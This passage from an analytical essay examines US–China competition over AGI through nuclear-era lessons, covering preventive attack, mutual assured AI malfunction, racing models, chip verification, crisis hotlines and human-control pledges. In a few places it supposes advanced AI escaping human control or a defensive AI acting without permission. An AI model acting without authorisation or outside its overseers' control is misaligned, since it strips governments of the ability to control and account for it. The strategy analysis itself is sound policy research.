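In this example, speed helps unless it makes each year more than about six and a half times as dangerous. Nobody can measure how much speed would change the yearly danger, but the study described next gives a reason to think speed would increase it.

### When a government might attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked what would make a state use force over AGI. They assumed rapid technical progress and studied its political effects, setting out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applying them to three scenarios. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

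The newsletter Import AI lists the four conditions: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. These are close to the quantities in the earlier calculation of preventive war.

The study found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It would be highest if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. This counts against Kreps, because a government that is behind in a fast race has less time to catch up and so has more reason to consider using force, even if it can see the race clearly.

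The study concluded that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb was that its planners expected a long war. A government that thought AGI had made victory quick and easy would not have that reason to hold back.

Attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how well force might work. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the Allied campaign against a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. One raid failed. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs but set production back by only a few months. The Germans then tried to move the heavy water out by ferry, and saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies needed several attacks on what they believed was the programme's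 main bottleneck, and because they were already at war with Germany, they did not have to worry about starting a war.

An attack on a rival's AI would have many targets. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models and the people who build them. Destroying some of these might only delay the rival, while risking a war with a nuclear power. American officials considered a simpler attack in the 1960s, on China's few nuclear plants, but even that never took place.

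Uncertainty about AGI could encourage or discourage a preventive attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract republished in Argentina, notes that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from running great risks over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the 2025 collection, lean towards restraint. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and think that a country with a lead would be too unsure of the lead's size and duration to gamble on it. A would-be attacker's doubt of this kind can protect other countries.

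### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller points out that the AI race can cause a war only if leaders have a motive to use force and also decide that using it would be worth the consequences. Most writing on AGI deals with the motive, but Mueller concentrates on the decision to attack and describes three ways to influence it.

The first is denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can guard its data centres, hide them, or build spares. It has to pay for these measures in advance, and the spending may slow its own progress in the race. An enemy can also look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also counts attacking the enemy's weapons first as denial, but this risks starting the war the country hoped to avoid.

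A country can instead threaten punishment. This may work well against large attacks, since any government that thought of bombing American data centres would have to consider the American nuclear arsenal. It works less well against small attacks, because nobody is likely to believe a threat of nuclear war over the corruption of a training run, the long process in which a model learns from data. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not be enough either. A country that was losing the race might willingly give up its own weaker AI industry to cripple a stronger one. A saboteur who expects to remain anonymous also has little reason to fear punishment.

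Mueller's third approach is reassurance, which makes peace look better than fighting. He mentions Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because they saw no tolerable future without one. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. The United States could offer shared technology, joint projects between companies or more openness about its plans, though a rival would have to believe that these benefits would continue after the race ended.

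Some of these measures work against each other. A country cannot both protect its data centres from attack and leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also help it catch up, and the weapons needed to punish an attack look threatening. Mueller therefore favours steps with few such drawbacks, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers, which would give the rival little new reason for fear.

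### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats against AI projects could also be the basis of stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

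Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state close to becoming the only one with superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself could endanger them if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, by physically damaging its data centres. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They would combine MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive with rivals.

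The most serious difficulty is knowing when to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND strategist, argues that superintelligence will come through many small steps, with no obvious point at which sabotage is justified. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has a 1 per cent chance of making a decisive breakthrough in a given month. Spies would detect a real breakthrough nine times in ten, but would also report a false one in a tenth of the months without a breakthrough. A report of a breakthrough would then be right only about 8 per cent of the time.

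Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy the hundreds of AI targets inside the other without using nuclear weapons. The threat of attack might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could then prevent the attack. He and two RAND colleagues warned that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

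The proposal addresses some of this. Sabotage can begin with small, secret operations, so a government acting on a doubtful report need not start by bombing hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues also present MAIM partly as a prediction. If rivals are going to sabotage threatening projects anyway, it may be better for everyone to know beforehand.

But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent. If a training run failed, the engineers might blame a software fault, and their government would learn nothing from the sabotage. They might equally blame a rival for a real software fault, which could lead to a confrontation that neither country had chosen. The threat would be clearer if both sides agreed on a forbidden activity and could check for it, but they would need to see much more of each other's AI work than they do now.

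The comparison with the Cold War is also weaker than it looks. Mutual assured destruction rested on each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM depends on the ability to strike first with some success, the condition Wohlstetter and Schelling considered dangerous. The strike would target computers, which is less terrifying than attacking nuclear forces but also easier to contemplate.

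### Surviving the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a Cold War lesson that MAIM leaves out, that a country is less likely to be attacked if it can survive the attack. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They accept that nobody knows how AGI will arrive, so their strategy is meant to avoid disaster however it arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

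A country that could withstand a surprise would have less reason to attack out of fear, much as a submarine force gave a nuclear power less reason to fire early. Resilience would also protect the country if its forecasts were wrong, since it is useful whether AGI takes two years or twenty. But the comparison with submarines is limited, because even a few that survive an attack can inflict terrible damage, whereas a few surviving data centres might not be enough to keep up with a rival that was improving very quickly.

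Mazarr proposes a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks involving AI. He acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan also relies on AI improving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an advantage in everything. The forecasts of November 2026 make that less certain. Mazarr is more convincing when he argues that factories, experiments and armed forces would take time to turn a clever system's ideas into power.

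### Two countries in a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a formal model to examine why two countries might race even if both would be better off going slowly. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and it gains more than the other, but AGI from an accelerated programme brings greater risks.

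An invented example with these ingredients shows what can happen. Let being first be worth 10 and being second 4. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, it has an 80 per cent chance. Accelerated AGI costs both countries an extra amount R, because its dangers do not stop at borders. Each country's expected result is then:

| | If the rival goes at the normal pace | If the rival accelerates |
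|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 7 | 5.2 − 0.8R |
| Accelerate | 8.8 − 0.8R | 7 − R |

If R is 2, accelerating gives 7.2 instead of 7 against a slow rival and 5 instead of 3.6 against a fast one. Both sides therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 7 if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

If R is 5, a country does best by matching its rival's pace. Against a slow rival, the normal pace gives a payoff of 7 and accelerating gives only 4.8, while against a fast rival, accelerating gives 2 and the normal pace 1.2. Two cautious countries can now stay cautious, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

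Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and so hold the same beliefs about the risks. Without that assumption, a race is harder to avoid. If one government thinks R is 2 and the other thinks it is 5, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will accelerate too, even though it understands the danger. Even two governments that both put R at 5 may race if each wrongly thinks the other puts it at 2. They conclude that cooperation must rest on common knowledge of the risks, which Holloway thought the nuclear powers had achieved by the mid-1950s.

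*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker race, in a "suicide region". If a country expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys AGI, the danger cancels out when it compares its choices, leaving only the prize for being first. It may then race even when it expects a net loss from racing. The invented example comes close to this once the rival accelerates. With R at 5, if only one country slows down, the expected damage falls only from 5 to 4, and that country gives up 1.8 in other benefits.

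That conclusion depends on the rival racing whatever the country does. A country that thought its own restraint might slow the rival down, or that its own haste would make a disaster more likely, could not treat the danger as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's, because the dangers are greater than supporters of racing admit and the first country to build AGI may still not gain a decisive advantage. In the suicide region model, verifying an agreement slows the race during development but can make the last stage, when one side might suddenly break out, less stable.

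*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled the United States and China as players who could cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each country did better by choosing sabotage whatever the other did. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike worsened the outcome. Cooperation could become possible when Root added dangers that grew over time and threatened both countries. These results support the prediction in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other, but they don't support the hope that the conflict would go no further than sabotage.

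None of these models can show how likely a war is, because their results depend on numbers that modelers have to choose. They are more useful for showing which beliefs affect the results.

### What to tell leaders about AI

Drawing on RAND's work on preventive attack, Import AI asks whether experts should try to convince leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful if leaders are most likely to attack when they believe this.

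A RAND exercise suggests that such beliefs affect what people are willing to do. In sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government on a rival's AGI project. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise did not assign these beliefs at random, so those who favoured aggression may have differed in other ways. Participants were also making recommendations in a game, which is easier than ordering an attack.

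Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power. He doubts that the American government could control the message even if it wanted to, because AI companies have a strong reason to make large promises to investors. The government has made little effort to temper the message. Rendall and colleagues recount that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

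Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution because they would have no reason to protect data centres, negotiate with a rival or slow down a dangerous project, and they might panic if AGI then arrived suddenly. The invented race also shows that belief in AI's power can encourage either racing or caution. Leaders who expect a large prize for being first have more reason to race, while those who expect hastily built AGI to harm everyone, including its owner, can sustain caution more easily, provided that their rivals expect this too. Eisenhower described a similar shared danger to the Soviet leaders at Geneva when he told them about fallout drifting across the hemisphere.

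Experts could therefore warn frankly about the dangers of AGI and also admit that nobody knows whether it would give its first owner a lasting military advantage. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are one reason to question that advantage. Warning about AGI would be harder than warning about fallout, because physicists in both countries could measure radioactivity, while specialists still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI.

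There is little sign so far that the United States or China is preparing to attack the other's AI projects. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

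## What rivals can learn about each other's AI

American weather planes detected the unannounced first Soviet atomic test of August 1949 by catching its radioactive dust on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, probably nothing similar would reveal the arrival of superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China is likely to know when the other has reached it, and people may take time to recognise it even in their own country. Kreps thought a fast AI race could be safe if rivals saw each other's progress.

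### Chips, data centres and software

Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile launchers, and inspectors later checked some of what satellites could not show. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Both governments could accept the result because experts from either side could repeat the measurement.

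Parts of an AI programme are physical too. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and satellites can photograph the large data centres that hold them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare advanced chips with the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb, and one argues that governments could check compliance with an AI treaty about as easily as with past nuclear treaties if they concentrated on hardware.

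The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A thief who steals a trained model can also copy it and run it on other computers, while one who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

Counting chips also reveals less than counting missiles. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or help plan a military operation. Their performance also depends on software, which satellites cannot photograph. American analysts could know China's computing power to within 10 per cent and still badly underestimate Chinese AI if they didn't know that Chinese engineers had found methods that need only a third as much computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans in early 2025 with a model that seemed to have cost far less to train than its American competitors.

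Companies can keep finished models to themselves for months, and armed forces seldom explain what they use AI for. An inspector with full access to a military model would still have trouble judging it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and produce evidence about its behaviour that all experts would accept. A treaty banning a dangerous kind of AI would therefore be much harder to check than the treaty that banned the SS-20 missile.

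Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building verification into AI chips. Each chip would have a small extra processor that could prove how the owner had used the chip. An international body would register chips and data centres and supervise the factories. If two groups of countries distrusted each other, each group could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

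Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices for tampering. If they sampled one device in 1,000, their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If 3,000 devices were doctored, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 95 per cent, so a country would find it hard to equip a large secret training project with doctored devices. But someone who only wanted to smuggle out a finished model might need to doctor just one device, and the chance of sampling it would be one in 1,000. The scheme would do more to correct mistakes about how much AI a rival is building than about what the rival does with a model it already has. The two governments would also have to agree on a design that neither suspected the other of secretly weakening.

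### Progress that observers failed to foresee

Anyone can try a public AI model, but people who follow these models closely have predicted the next ones poorly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, were among the furthest off. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

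AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Company leaders may have been helped by seeing models before release. But they also have investors to impress, and a government that remembered the US air force's inflated missile estimates would have reason to discount their forecasts.

Existing models' capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Evaluators therefore keep needing harder tasks, because they cannot tell which model is better from a test that every model passes.

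At that rate, the length would triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. An intelligence report on a rival's AI could be badly out of date by the time a president read it. American analysts made a very large error about Soviet missiles in 1957, but once they had corrected it using satellites, the new count stayed roughly right for months.

The missile gap was an overestimate of Soviet strength, while most AI forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Leaders who have been surprised several times by AI progress may stop believing reports that a rival is far behind. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance in an age of advanced AI could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but could also reduce the temptation to strike first. Both could happen at once, because each country has reason to hurry if it fears its rival is pulling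 ahead, even if doubts about whether an attack would work keep it from striking.

### What American and Chinese leaders said in 2026

At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders heard each other describe the same danger from nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders have not yet had a similar exchange about AI.

In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that military AI could make miscalculation and escalation more likely, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same week, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle".

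On 24 September Xi Jinping urged Trump at the White House to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two governments still agreed during the visit to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the agreement in nearly the same terms as the White House's announcement, except that the latter used the term "super intelligence".

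In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

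These statements are weak evidence of what either leader privately believes. Khrushchev attacked Malenkov for publicly expressing a fear that Khrushchev privately shared. Xi may be sincerely worried about AI, but a country that is behind in a race also gains if the country ahead slows down. Trump has an interest in playing down dangers that might justify restrictions on American companies. Neither leader can therefore tell from the other's words whether he takes the danger seriously.

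### Explaining an incident

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the talks and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. These measures do not limit anyone's AI or include any way to check or enforce what the two sides promise.

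The best-known nuclear example is the hotline. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Soviet radar could have detected the aircraft but not their purpose.

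A similar link could make governments less likely to misread each other's intentions in an incident involving AI. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, imagines a country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity on the country's networks. A rival might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before either government understood what had happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline that would let one government tell the other that its AI had acted by accident or without permission, or that officials were still investigating.

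But a government that had ordered the attack might give the same explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government finds a hostile program in a military network and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival put it there on purpose. Suppose also that an innocent rival would call to explain 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty one would call with a false explanation 60 per cent of the time. A call should then lower the estimate only to about 31 per cent, while silence should raise it to about 73 per cent.

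A rival may not answer at all. Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An American official who expected a prompt call could mistake the delay for a sign of guilt.

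Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said publicly who will staff the new AI channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular use of the channel would at least teach each side how quickly the other normally answers. A caller could also make its account more convincing by sending technical records for the other side to check, but those records might reveal how a secret system works.

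### Promises of human control

Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement on human control covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, where both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

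Such promises address ignorance of a rival's intentions, in this case whether it would let a machine start a war. Each leader also learns something about what the other believes, since both have now publicly treated an automated war as unacceptable. A Chinese officer who wanted to automate nuclear launches would have to argue against what Xi has said publicly.

But neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Jiang warns that the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. For example, one might require a person to approve every target, while the other might only require a person to switch the system on. He wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control".

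The Modern War Institute essay cites a related worry of Herbert Lin's, that promises to keep humans in control often leave it unclear whether AI may assess the early warnings that leaders rely on. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Each country could keep its promise about launches while its leaders relied more and more on AI to assess whether an attack had begun.

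Other nuclear powers have promised less. Russia reportedly still has the partly automated Perimeter system. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command of its nuclear forces. If other states believe this, they are less uncertain about North Korea's intentions, but it does little to reassure them.

### Sharing knowledge about safety

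A government can also be wrong about its own AI, and its rivals may know something useful. Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release.

Jeffrey Ding, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing knowledge about complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A government can recommend coded locks for nuclear weapons to a rival without revealing much, but helping to install them may mean learning how the rival's weapons work and revealing how its own work. Similarly, a government could describe a common AI failure much more easily than it could let foreign engineers examine a military model.

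Better safety knowledge may not always make the world safer. Hatz also describes a model in which investing in safety increases the overall danger because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. An armed force that learned how to halve its AI's error rate might then use the AI for much more important tasks.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative urges nuclear powers to conduct fail-safe reviews. A government examines its own weapons, warning systems and command networks for ways that an accident, a false warning or an intruder could cause a launch. The United States conducted such a review at the end of the Cold War. A government can learn about its own systems this way without any other country's agreement. It could, for example, trace which intelligence reports rely on the same AI summary, the problem that worried Shanahan. But rivals would learn little more than that the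 review had happened, because publishing the weaknesses it found would help them attack.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The agreement deals mainly with ignorance about how models behave. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so it will do little to resolve their suspicions about each other's military AI. American and Chinese companies could still benefit from hearing about faults that others had found.

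Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks interest in AI safety could revive cooperation on nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The centre has begun a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that China, the United States and other nuclear powers might accept.

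Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats. It argues that armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will still be taking shape for years. The pace METR measured makes this less reassuring, because armed forces may keep adding better models to systems they already have. Perry World House also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so governments could refer to these in an agreement without opening secret programmes. That would mainly reduce ignorance about whether systems are reliable. Each government would also know which tests the other claimed to have run, but not whether it had run them.

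### Whether to reveal a capability

Governments have the most reason to hide some of the information their rivals most want. A military capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but that knowledge also lets the rival look for a way to defeat it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) argue that the choice to hide or reveal a capability depends on how easily the rival could counter it and whether its owner has anything to replace it.

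Suppose the United States had an AI system that could track 20 per cent of China's mobile missile launchers. Learning this would reassure Chinese leaders if they had believed the figure was 60 per cent, and alarm them if they had believed it was 5 per cent. Either way, they would want proof, since an American government that could track 60 per cent might also claim only 20. To prove the figure, the United States would have to show how the system worked. China could then change its decoys and routes until the system found hardly any launchers. The United States might accept that loss to calm a frightened rival, but its military planners would object.

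AI may make it harder to decide whether to reveal a capability, because rivals can counter some AI capabilities quickly. A navy that learns its submarines are too noisy needs years to build quieter ones, whereas a government that learns which software flaw a rival's AI has found may be able to fix it within days. States therefore have an especially strong reason to hide their ability to attack computer networks, and their rivals have to guess how good it is.

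Rivals cannot infer much from each other's silence about AI. Khrushchev was secretive because he had few missiles, but another government might be secretive because it had found something valuable. Boasting can also be dangerous, and the Modern War Institute essay, like Mueller, advises American officials to tone down sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, which could speed up a nuclear competition with both Russia and China.

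A country may also distrust a proposal for openness when it comes from a rival that is ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. Hatz's review includes the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later, when each was vulnerable to the other. China would be similarly suspicious of an American request to inspect its data centres while the United States was ahead, especially if the United States offered little access in return.

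Governments can more safely reveal how they control their own systems. China would gain little military advantage from learning that American officers compare an AI's warning with the original radar data, but it would have less reason to fear that a software error could start a war. The Americans would probably still keep some details secret, because an enemy that knew exactly how long the check took could try to attack before it was finished.
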